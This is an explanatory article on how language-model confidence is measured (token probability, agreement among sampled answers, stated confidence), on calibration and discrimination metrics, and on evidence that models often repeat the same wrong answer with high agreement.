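# Language model confidence when context is missing or degraded, and whether consistent answers are correct

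## How a language model's confidence is measured and what calibration means

A language model is a program that continues text one short piece at a time, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model's confidence in an answer is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the answer is right. People use these estimates to decide which answers to act on and which to check first. Confidence can be measured in several ways, which often give different numbers.

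Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chat assistant and asks how many days' notice the landlord must give. The software cuts the lease off after page four, and the notice clause is on page six. The tenant asks in ten new conversations and gets "30 days" every time, but the lease says 60. By one common measure, ten matching answers count as high confidence. How much the tenant can learn about the lease from them depends on how the model produced them and on whether anyone has checked how often such unanimous answers are correct for similar documents.

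### From probabilities to answers

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Slides from Stanford University describe generation as a loop in which the model computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, draws one token from that distribution, and repeats with the new token included. An answer drawn this way is called a sample, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

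A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the more likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 moves it towards the less likely ones (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*). Suppose the model in the lease conversation gives "30" a probability of 0.6, "60" 0.3 and "90" 0.1. At temperature 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

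With these numbers, ten samples all come out as "30" less than 1% of the time at temperature 1, but about 73% of the time at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model always picks the most likely token, so perfect consistency is trivial, as *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) points out. The tenant's ten identical answers could therefore come from a model that gives "30" a probability of only 0.6.

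Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured how temperature affects agreement between samples from a model trained to forecast news events. They drew ten samples on each of 296 questions at ten temperatures. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, the average share of samples giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37%. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the temperature is also reported. Users cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, ignores any temperature a user sets, according to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many models.

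Calibration also depends on how developers trained the model. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which penalises it for assigning the wrong probabilities. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, often by rewarding the outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. Concentrating probability on whichever output scores best can raise the reward. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) described this as a collapse of the model's predictions towards the most rewarded behaviour.

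### Three readings of one answer

Token probability, the probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, is the most direct measure of its confidence. Researchers often take the geometric mean over the tokens so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. A weakness of this measure is that an answer's probability is split among its different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

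Agreement avoids this problem. The researcher samples many answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures the largest group's share of the samples. That group's answer is called the majority answer. At temperature 1, the share estimates the total probability of all strings with that meaning. The third reading, stated confidence, is the probability the model outputs when asked for it, either as a number or in words such as "fairly sure".

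For the answer "30 days", the token probability might be 0.6, the agreement at temperature 0.5 might be 0.8, and the stated confidence might be 95%. All three can be accurate because they measure different things. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), altering a model's internal activity at the position that produces the answer left its stated confidence unchanged, while altering it just after the answer had a substantial effect. On this evidence, stated confidence comes from a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question and is not a readout of the token probabilities.

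In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each. The models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probability and 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. On easier benchmarks, stated confidence and token probability matched accuracy about equally well, with neither consistently closer.

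A model's stated confidence can vary with the format in which it is asked for, and can conflict with the model's own choices. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for their confidence in different formats and found that the results barely correlated. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or higher in about 13,000 of 15,000 replies. The researchers then let the models either answer the same questions, with a penalty for errors, or pass. The models passed in more than a quarter of the cases where they had stated 90 or higher.

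Token probability is a less reliable measure of confidence when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once the reasoning contains "so the answer is C", the token "C" has a probability close to 1 as the final answer, whether or not C is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this as a flaw in its planned analysis. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studied models that take images as well as text, found that the probability of the final answer rose during the reasoning at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

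### Calibration and discrimination

With several numbers on offer, a researcher needs a way to judge them. A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

Of the answers that get 0.7, then, 70% should be right. Real scores never meet this exactly, so researchers measure how far off they are. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

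ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Discrimination, a different property, is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

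A model might answer ten questions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.5. If three of the 0.9 answers and two of the 0.5 answers are right, overall accuracy is 50%.

- **ECE.** The gap is 0.3 in the first group (0.9 against 0.6) and 0.1 in the second (0.5 against 0.4). Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.20.
- **Brier score.** The three right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the two wrong ones 0.81 each, and the five answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. The sum is 2.90 and the mean 0.29.
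- **AUROC.** Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 of them, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer is ahead in 4. That gives (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

The second and third rows of the table use the same answers as the first but different confidence scores. In the second row, every answer has a score of 0.5, the average accuracy. In the third, each right answer has a score of 0.95 and each wrong one 0.85.

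| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.5 on five | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on the right ones, 0.85 on the wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same three values for a constant score in a simulation with 100,000 questions. The score in the last row has a very poor ECE, yet a user who checks every answer scored below 0.9 catches every error. Its calibration is also easy to fix by relabelling 0.95 as 1 and 0.85 as 0, but relabelling can't make the constant score separate right answers from wrong ones.

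The Brier score mixes the two properties, and a standard decomposition pulls them apart:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of equal confidence. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it depends only on how often the model is right. For the first row of the table, calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29. Most of that score is uncertainty, and the low resolution means that accuracy differs very little between confidence groups.

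A score can have a low ECE because it stays close to the average accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement on the 842 questions for which they had all the readings, after recalibrating both. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models were small and came from one family, so the size of the difference may not carry over to others.

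Two confidence scores can also rank answers equally well but differ in calibration. Sarfati and colleagues compared their forecaster's stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe had an ECE of 0.044 and stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, mostly because the model was overconfident when it stated high confidence. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

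### The text before the answer changes the reading

Comparisons between token probability and stated confidence have reached opposite conclusions about which is better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that this is partly because of where researchers read the token probability. They tested five open post-trained models on four question sets, for 20 settings in total, and asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict of right or wrong fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The bare version of that text was the question followed by "Answer:", and the other version was the original prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability.

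The same answers had a mean token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. With the bare question, the ECE of stated confidence and that of token probability differed by 0.304 on average. Changing the prompt shifted this gap by 0.287, nearly its full size. For AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189. Under either metric, changing the prompt clearly reversed which of the two confidence scores looked better in 8 of the 20 settings.

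The AUROC of token probability, which depends only on how the answers are ranked, rose from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, passing that of stated confidence, which stayed at 0.702. The ranking must therefore have changed, whereas a change of scale alone could explain the result for ECE. Most of the effect came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and very little from the request for a probability. A plausible reason is that a chat model given a bare question tends to open with a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability however confident the model is. The shift also appeared in four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters, and was weaker in base models. Kim and Kang tested short factual answers without written reasoning. They advise reading token probability under the prompt that produced the answer, and setting any threshold under that same prompt.

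A model's stated confidence can also depend on whether an answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six post-trained models the same answer either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's reply.

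### Base models, post-trained models and the set of questions

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, measuring confidence by the agreement among 50 answers sampled per question at temperature 1. Base models that answered directly, including very small ones, were well calibrated in nearly every case. The researchers attribute this to the training objective. If a base model gives its majority answer 70% of the probability on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from it would improve the model's predictions of text, and training should find such a simple improvement. This argument requires that the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing, which long reasoning prevents. Base models that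 reasoned through mathematics problems were indeed miscalibrated. They were underconfident, since the majority answer was almost always right even though only a weak majority of samples gave it.

Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found overconfidence when they measured confidence by token probability on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. In Qwen3 4B, a small model, ECE rose from 4 to 24 points. Most people use post-trained models, so the tenant benefits little from the good calibration of base models.

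Adjusting the temperature can partly correct a model's calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of one post-trained model, but warned that heavier reward training might damage calibration in ways that this couldn't fix. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) chose the temperature for each of four models so that average agreement matched accuracy on a few questions with known answers. Five questions were enough, but the best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across the models. Both approaches require questions with known answers, and the chosen temperature suits questions similar to those.

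Calibration depends on the choice of questions by definition, because the probability in P(correct | confidence = p) is taken over a set of questions, and a different set can give a different result for the same model. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) shows this with a model that always reports the same confidence q. If its accuracy is a, its ECE is |a − q|. A model that always reports 0.9 therefore has an ECE of zero on questions it gets right 90% of the time and 0.5 on questions it gets right 40% of the time, even though it behaves the same way on both sets.

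A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether a score is calibrated. Even with a calibrated score, one in ten answers scored 0.9 should be false. The tenant's ten replies don't test calibration either, because they are all samples on one question and give only one data point, a wrong answer with an agreement of 1.0. To find out how often unanimous answers are right for leases with missing pages, someone would have to collect many such leases, sample ten answers for each, and check the unanimous ones. A count made on complete leases would not measure this, and how well calibration holds when the questions change has to be measured case by case.

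## Why agreement among repeated answers can signal correctness

The ten matching replies the tenant received would be evidence of what the lease says if the model gives matching answers more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Theory and experiments support this for some models and some kinds of question. The argument depends on how a model's wrong answers are distributed, and repeated answers to a single question are not enough to determine that.

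### Formulas for agreement and entropy

Suppose a researcher draws K samples on one question and puts answers with the same meaning into one group. If group c contains n_c samples, its share is s_c = n_c / K. Then:

majority answer = the group c with the largest s_c

agreement = the largest s_c

response entropy = −Σ s_c × ln(s_c), summed over all groups.

The majority answer is the one with the most votes, even if it doesn't get more than half. If ten replies about the lease split into six for "30 days", three for "60 days" and one for "90 days", agreement is 0.6 and response entropy is 0.90. Entropy is 0 when all ten match and 2.30 when all ten differ. It also depends on how the minority votes are split, while agreement does not. If six replies match, agreement is 0.6 whether the other four all give the same answer or four different ones, but entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in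 the second.

The grouping step needs a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if a language model judged that each implies the other in the context of the question. They called the entropy over these groups semantic entropy. Their main version adds up the token probabilities of the strings in each group. A simpler version counts samples, as in the formulas above, and worked about as well.

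Grouping answers can go wrong, as *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. One sample gave "1998" and two gave "1 October 1998". The grouping rule separated the year from the full date, so the entropy was high even though the answers were compatible. A rule that is too loose lowers the entropy by hiding real disagreement.

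Small samples bias the majority answer's share upward. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the majority answer in ten samples has an average share of 0.62, because whichever answer happens to be ahead counts as the majority. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, remove most of this bias by choosing the majority answer on one half of the samples and measuring its share on the other half. Even with unlimited samples, the exact share is what they call "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity", since a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample.

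### From majority voting to a measure of confidence

Researchers first used agreement to choose answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning, sampled 40 solutions per question and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% with a single solution at temperature 0 to 74.4%. They found that agreement was strongly correlated with accuracy on these problems, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model was unsure.

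One example shows why agreement might signal correctness. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he travels between the stops. At temperature 0, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. The two correct solutions agreed even though they used different methods, and the incorrect one gave a different answer.

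The general argument has three premises:

1. Each sample is a separate attempt at the question.
2. Successful attempts end in the same answer, because the question has only one right answer.
3. Failed attempts end in different answers, because there are many ways to go wrong.

If all three hold, an answer that many samples share is probably right.

The idea of separate attempts comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, an old result about voting. As *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) sets it out, the theorem assumes two options and independent voters who are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right once the votes are in:

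P(majority right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d),

where p is each voter's probability of being right and d is the winning margin in votes. With 14 advisers and p = 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

Samples from one model don't fit this theorem well. The random draws for one sample don't affect the next, so they are independent in a narrow sense, but they all come from the same model and prompt. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time on average. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every question, ten matching answers are right 99.98% of the time. If it is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, ten matching answers are right only 70% of the time, the same as a single answer. Only checking the model's answers to many questions against known answers can distinguish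 these cases.

How much the attempts vary also matters. LaMDA, another Google model, solved 17.1% of the GSM8K problems with a single solution to each at temperature 0. When Wang, Wei and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and took a vote over the temperature-0 solutions, accuracy rose only to 19.2%. A vote over 40 sampled solutions to the same prompt reached 27.7%.

The assumption that correct answers match is safe for arithmetic and short factual questions. It is less reliable when a question has several acceptable answers, because a model that alternates between two correct ones will show low agreement.

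Inferring correctness from agreement depends mostly on the premise that wrong answers scatter, which can fail. Farquhar and colleagues found that a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar one, though only the random draw had changed. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations and detect them using entropy. But a model that learned a common misconception from its training text will repeat it consistently, and they state that their method doesn't help in that case. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested the premise directly and found that written reasoning makes a model's errors more concentrated, as the next section discusses.

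### What a vote recovers

Two made-up questions show how much the majority answer's accuracy depends on how probability is spread among the wrong answers. On both, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. The remaining 0.6 is split evenly among six wrong answers on the first question and goes to a single wrong answer on the second. The table gives the probability that the majority answer is right, with ties broken at random.

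| Samples | Six wrong answers at 0.1 each | One wrong answer at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 76% | 27% |
| 40 | 99% | 10% |

A single sample is equally likely to be correct on both questions, but with more samples the vote becomes almost certain to be right on one and wrong on the other. Agreement is also higher on the question the vote gets wrong, where it settles near 0.6, than on the question it gets right, where it settles near 0.4.

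The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can find the right answer even when the model is right only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are diverse. It also says that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this is true only for questions where the right answer is the most probable one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the probability that voting returns the right one falls to zero as samples are added.

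What voting does recover is the model's most probable answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound on how fast this happens. If the model can give A different answers and the most probable one leads the next by γ, then

P(vote returns the most probable answer) ≥ 1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2).

For the question with six scattered wrong answers, A is 7 and γ is 0.3, so 100 samples guarantee at least a 93% chance that the vote picks the model's most likely answer. The actual chance is higher, already about 99% with 40 samples. The formula doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, so voting reduces the randomness of sampling but doesn't correct errors in how the model ranks the answers.

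On a mixed set of questions, both effects occur. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B judge nine times whether AI agents' work met each item on a checklist. On 80.2% of the items, a single judgement was right more often than not, and voting raised accuracy to nearly 100%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed because the researchers sorted the items using the same nine runs, but the steady decline is what the formulas predict. Overall accuracy can therefore rise with the first few votes and then fall.

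Voting also can't select an answer that the model never produces. When Wang, Wei and colleagues tested models on joining the last letters of words, one of the smaller models scored 0% both with a single solution and with a vote among 40.

### Why training can tie agreement to accuracy

None of this gives a reason to expect a model's most probable answer to be right, or the probability it assigns to that answer to match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues offer the strongest theoretical reason so far to expect that match. They derive it from the way developers train base models, without assuming that wrong answers scatter.

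They treat the model as a classifier, a program that assigns a probability to each label in a set, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture. Here the labels are the possible answers, the prediction is the majority answer, and the confidence is the agreement that unlimited samples at temperature 1 would show. They can then ask whether this classifier is calibrated on a set of questions.

The next step links calibration to the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Take all the questions on which the model gives its majority answer a probability of c, and let a be the share of them on which that answer is right. The part of the average loss that depends on c is

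L(c) = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c),

which is lowest when c = a. In the earlier example of a base model that gives 0.7 and is right 60% of the time, lowering c to 0.6 reduces this part of the loss from 0.696 to 0.673. To make that change, one scales down the probability of every wording of the majority answer by the same factor and scales up everything else to compensate.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that an adjustment of this kind can lower a model's loss if and only if the model is miscalibrated at some level of confidence. This holds for any model and any way of grouping the answers.

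This alone doesn't show that real models are calibrated. To reach that conclusion, the researchers assume that training on a large body of text finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work partly supports this assumption, but nobody has proved it for large language models.

The researchers prove that a small addition to the network can make this adjustment if the model has internal estimates, before and during writing, of how likely the finished answer is to be the majority answer. The estimates are needed from the start because the model writes one token at a time. To make every wording of an answer less likely by the right amount, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. The estimates concern only what the model will write, so the model doesn't need to have the correct answer.

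The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone and the questions resemble its training text. A model can be calibrated on several kinds of question at once if it can also identify which kind each question is. If leases with missing pages were a recognisable part of the training text, training would push a base model to spread its samples over 30, 60 and 90 days according to how often each period applies to such leases.

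The more than 650 evaluations described earlier tested these predictions on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were mathematics problems from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each model answered in two styles, a word or phrase and a full sentence, and also answered the mathematics problems with written reasoning. Base models that answered without written reasoning were well calibrated in both styles, and larger models were more accurate but no better calibrated.

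The researchers also tested the condition directly by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers a model would give and how often. They tested five Qwen base models on GSM8K with all three answer styles, for a total of 15 combinations. Models were well calibrated in the combinations where the add-on predicted their answers well. Both prediction and calibration were poor when models wrote out their reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

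They compared three versions of one Mistral model to isolate the effect of post-training. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated. A third version, trained further to favour answers that people or automatic judges preferred, was clearly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because imitation training uses the same kind of loss as the original training and preference training doesn't.

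Models were no longer calibrated when they reasoned in writing. Base models became underconfident, as described earlier, while post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. The underconfident cases resemble the made-up question with six scattered wrong answers. The theory allows for these failures but doesn't predict whether a model will be underconfident or overconfident.

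The support for treating agreement as a sign of correctness is therefore strong, but only for base models giving short answers to familiar kinds of question, and only on average over many questions. The theory makes no predictions about post-trained models. Even for base models, Nakkiran and colleagues expect an exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it doesn't resemble the training text in the way the theory requires.

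### How well consistency measures perform

Judged by discrimination instead of calibration, measures based on repeated sampling have done well even on post-trained models.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six post-trained models and five question sets, with ten samples per question. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. Entropy over exact strings reached only 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning accounted for most of the advantage over the classifier. The researchers left out the source passages that accompany some of the questions, because models that could read them made too few errors to study. The models therefore answered from memory, and scatter among their answers revealed many of the gaps in their knowledge. The researchers concluded that arbitrary errors made up a large part of these models' mistakes,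 which supports the premise that wrong answers scatter for models of that generation.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) compared four uncertainty measures on Llama 3.2 3B, a small post-trained model. The first two were the model's stated confidence and the probability of the whole answer. The third, sample consistency, was the average pairwise similarity among five sampled answers. The fourth, a combined method called CoCoA, multiplies an uncertainty score based on the answer's probability by the answer's average dissimilarity to ten other samples. The table shows the results on SQuAD, where the model reads a passage, and on TriviaQA, where it answers from memory.

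| Measure | SQuAD: ECE | SQuAD: AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (one reply) | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.309 | 0.700 |
| Sample consistency (separate runs) | 0.149 | 0.758 | 0.134 | 0.793 |
| Answer probability | 0.122 | 0.836 | 0.147 | 0.841 |
| CoCoA | 0.062 | 0.844 | 0.167 | 0.841 |

Sample consistency ranked answers much better than stated confidence on both sets, and answer probability ranked them better still. Sample consistency had the lowest calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA. The ECE figures are less reliable than the AUROC figures because the researchers rescaled answer probability and CoCoA to run from 0 to 1 using the range of scores in each set, and a different rescaling would change the ECE. Average similarity between pairs is also lower than agreement. If answers split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two random samples match only 46% of the time,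 although 60% of samples give the most common answer. This may be one reason consistency averaged 38% on TriviaQA while accuracy was 51%.

When Hobelsberger and colleagues kept only answers with a CoCoA score above 0.8, accuracy rose from 61% to 87% on TriviaQA, with about half the answers left, and from 68% to 89% on GSM8K, with 39% left. For the SQuAD result, they removed questions that the passage doesn't answer, a restriction that matters for the tenant. They also caution that sample consistency fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer.

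Ten random samples give a noisy reading. If an answer's true probability is 0.5, its share in ten samples has a standard error of 0.16. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that for answers of two to four tokens, 30% to 50% of the samples were exact duplicates of earlier ones. They replaced random sampling with beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable partial answers at each token and ends with ten different complete answers. The uncertainty of an answer y is then its average dissimilarity to the ten candidates b_i, weighted by their probabilities:

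U(y) = Σ w_i × (1 − similarity(b_i, y)),

where the weights w_i are the candidates' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. This ignores every answer outside the top ten, but it removes the random noise. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the trade is worthwhile whenever the ten candidates hold more than 1 − 1/(2√10), or 84.2%, of the total probability. In a test on TriviaQA only 23% of the questions met this condition, but it is stricter than necessary, and beam search helped far more widely.

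Beam search was tested with five consistency measures on six models, with scores averaged over six question sets. The score is 0 if discarding the least confident answers is no better than discarding at random, and 1 if it is as good as discarding the worst answers first. Beam search improved the score for 29 of the 30 combinations of measure and model and tied on the last, though many gains were small. For the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the simplest measure's score rose from 0.505 to 0.543. The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, and the method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

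That measure also worked better on the base version than on the post-trained version in all three model families. For Gemma 3 4B, the base version scored 0.650 and the post-trained version scored 0.252. This agrees with the pattern Nakkiran and colleagues found, although the score here reflects ranking, not calibration.

In an illustration from the same paper, a model is asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which is Melbourne, and answers "Canberra" in all five samples. Beam search lowers the confidence estimate from 1 to a more accurate 0.9, but that is still high for a wrong answer.

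Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured agreement on five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 50 samples per question on three sets of hard questions. Agreement measured on held-out samples had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, but its ECE was still large, between 0.17 and 0.67. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of 84% but an accuracy of 48%. Using held-out samples changed the ECE by no more than 0.02, so the limited number of samples explains very little of the gap. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found only a weak positive correlation between agreement and correctness on complete questions.

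Results for reasoning models are mixed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and question set, but notes that agreement is not a probability of being right. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), agreement became a better signal of correctness with more samples but remained worse than the model's stated confidence. Combining the two measures with only two samples worked better than using either one alone with many more.

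## Agreement on wrong answers when the question is complete

In the lease example, the software cut off the page that held the answer. The effect of losing that page depends on how often a model repeats a wrong answer when nothing is missing. Exam questions can be used to measure this because they are complete and have known answers. On hard exam questions, models from 2025 and early 2026 often repeated the same wrong answer.

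### An audit of 265,000 samples

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding analysed samples that 53 members of a graduate computer science course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each participant drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Participants wrote their own prompts, and their questions overlapped, so Ding could check whether an error recurred under different prompts.

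Agreement was positively rank-correlated with the correctness of the majority answer in all 12 test conditions. The correlation, where 0 means no association, ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. One likely reason it was lower on GPQA is that a four-option question has only three wrong answers, so wrong samples often match.

The table shows the GPQA results. The second and last rows cover the same questions. The third row comes from a separate comparison in which mini wrote out its reasoning.

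| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Questions with agreement of 0.8 or more | Majority answer wrong on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement, but it was no more accurate than mini, and its agreement correlated less strongly with correctness (0.20, against 0.35 for mini). Among GPT-4.1 answers with agreement of at least 0.8, almost as many were wrong as right. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though their prompts differed.

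Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

The data have weaknesses. The participants took the same course and may have exchanged code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions, using known versions of mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement (0.89 against 0.82) at the same accuracy of 48%, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference in calibration. A few GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer listed as correct, which inflates the error rates.

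Ding saw a similar pattern in an exploratory check of three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94 and was right on 58% of the questions. When its agreement was at least 0.8, it was wrong 36% of the time. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63% of the questions and wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Ding couldn't set the temperature for these models, so the figures aren't comparable with those for GPT-4.1. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, so the 48% measured for one model on one hard set shouldn't be used as a general error rate.

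### Shared option order

The options appear in the same order in all 50 samples of a question, so if a model favours one position, agreement rises even without any knowledge of the subject. To measure the effect, Ding put the options of 48 questions into two new random orders. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though the margins of error were wide. Mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

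In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked newer models 1,700 science and law questions eight times in the original order and in eight different orders. Twelve of the models were open imitations of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. These twelve chose the same option in all eight repetitions on 92% to 100% of the questions, as expected, because they always pick the most probable option, much like a chat model at temperature 0. Across the eight different orders, however, they gave at least one wrong answer on 23% to 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

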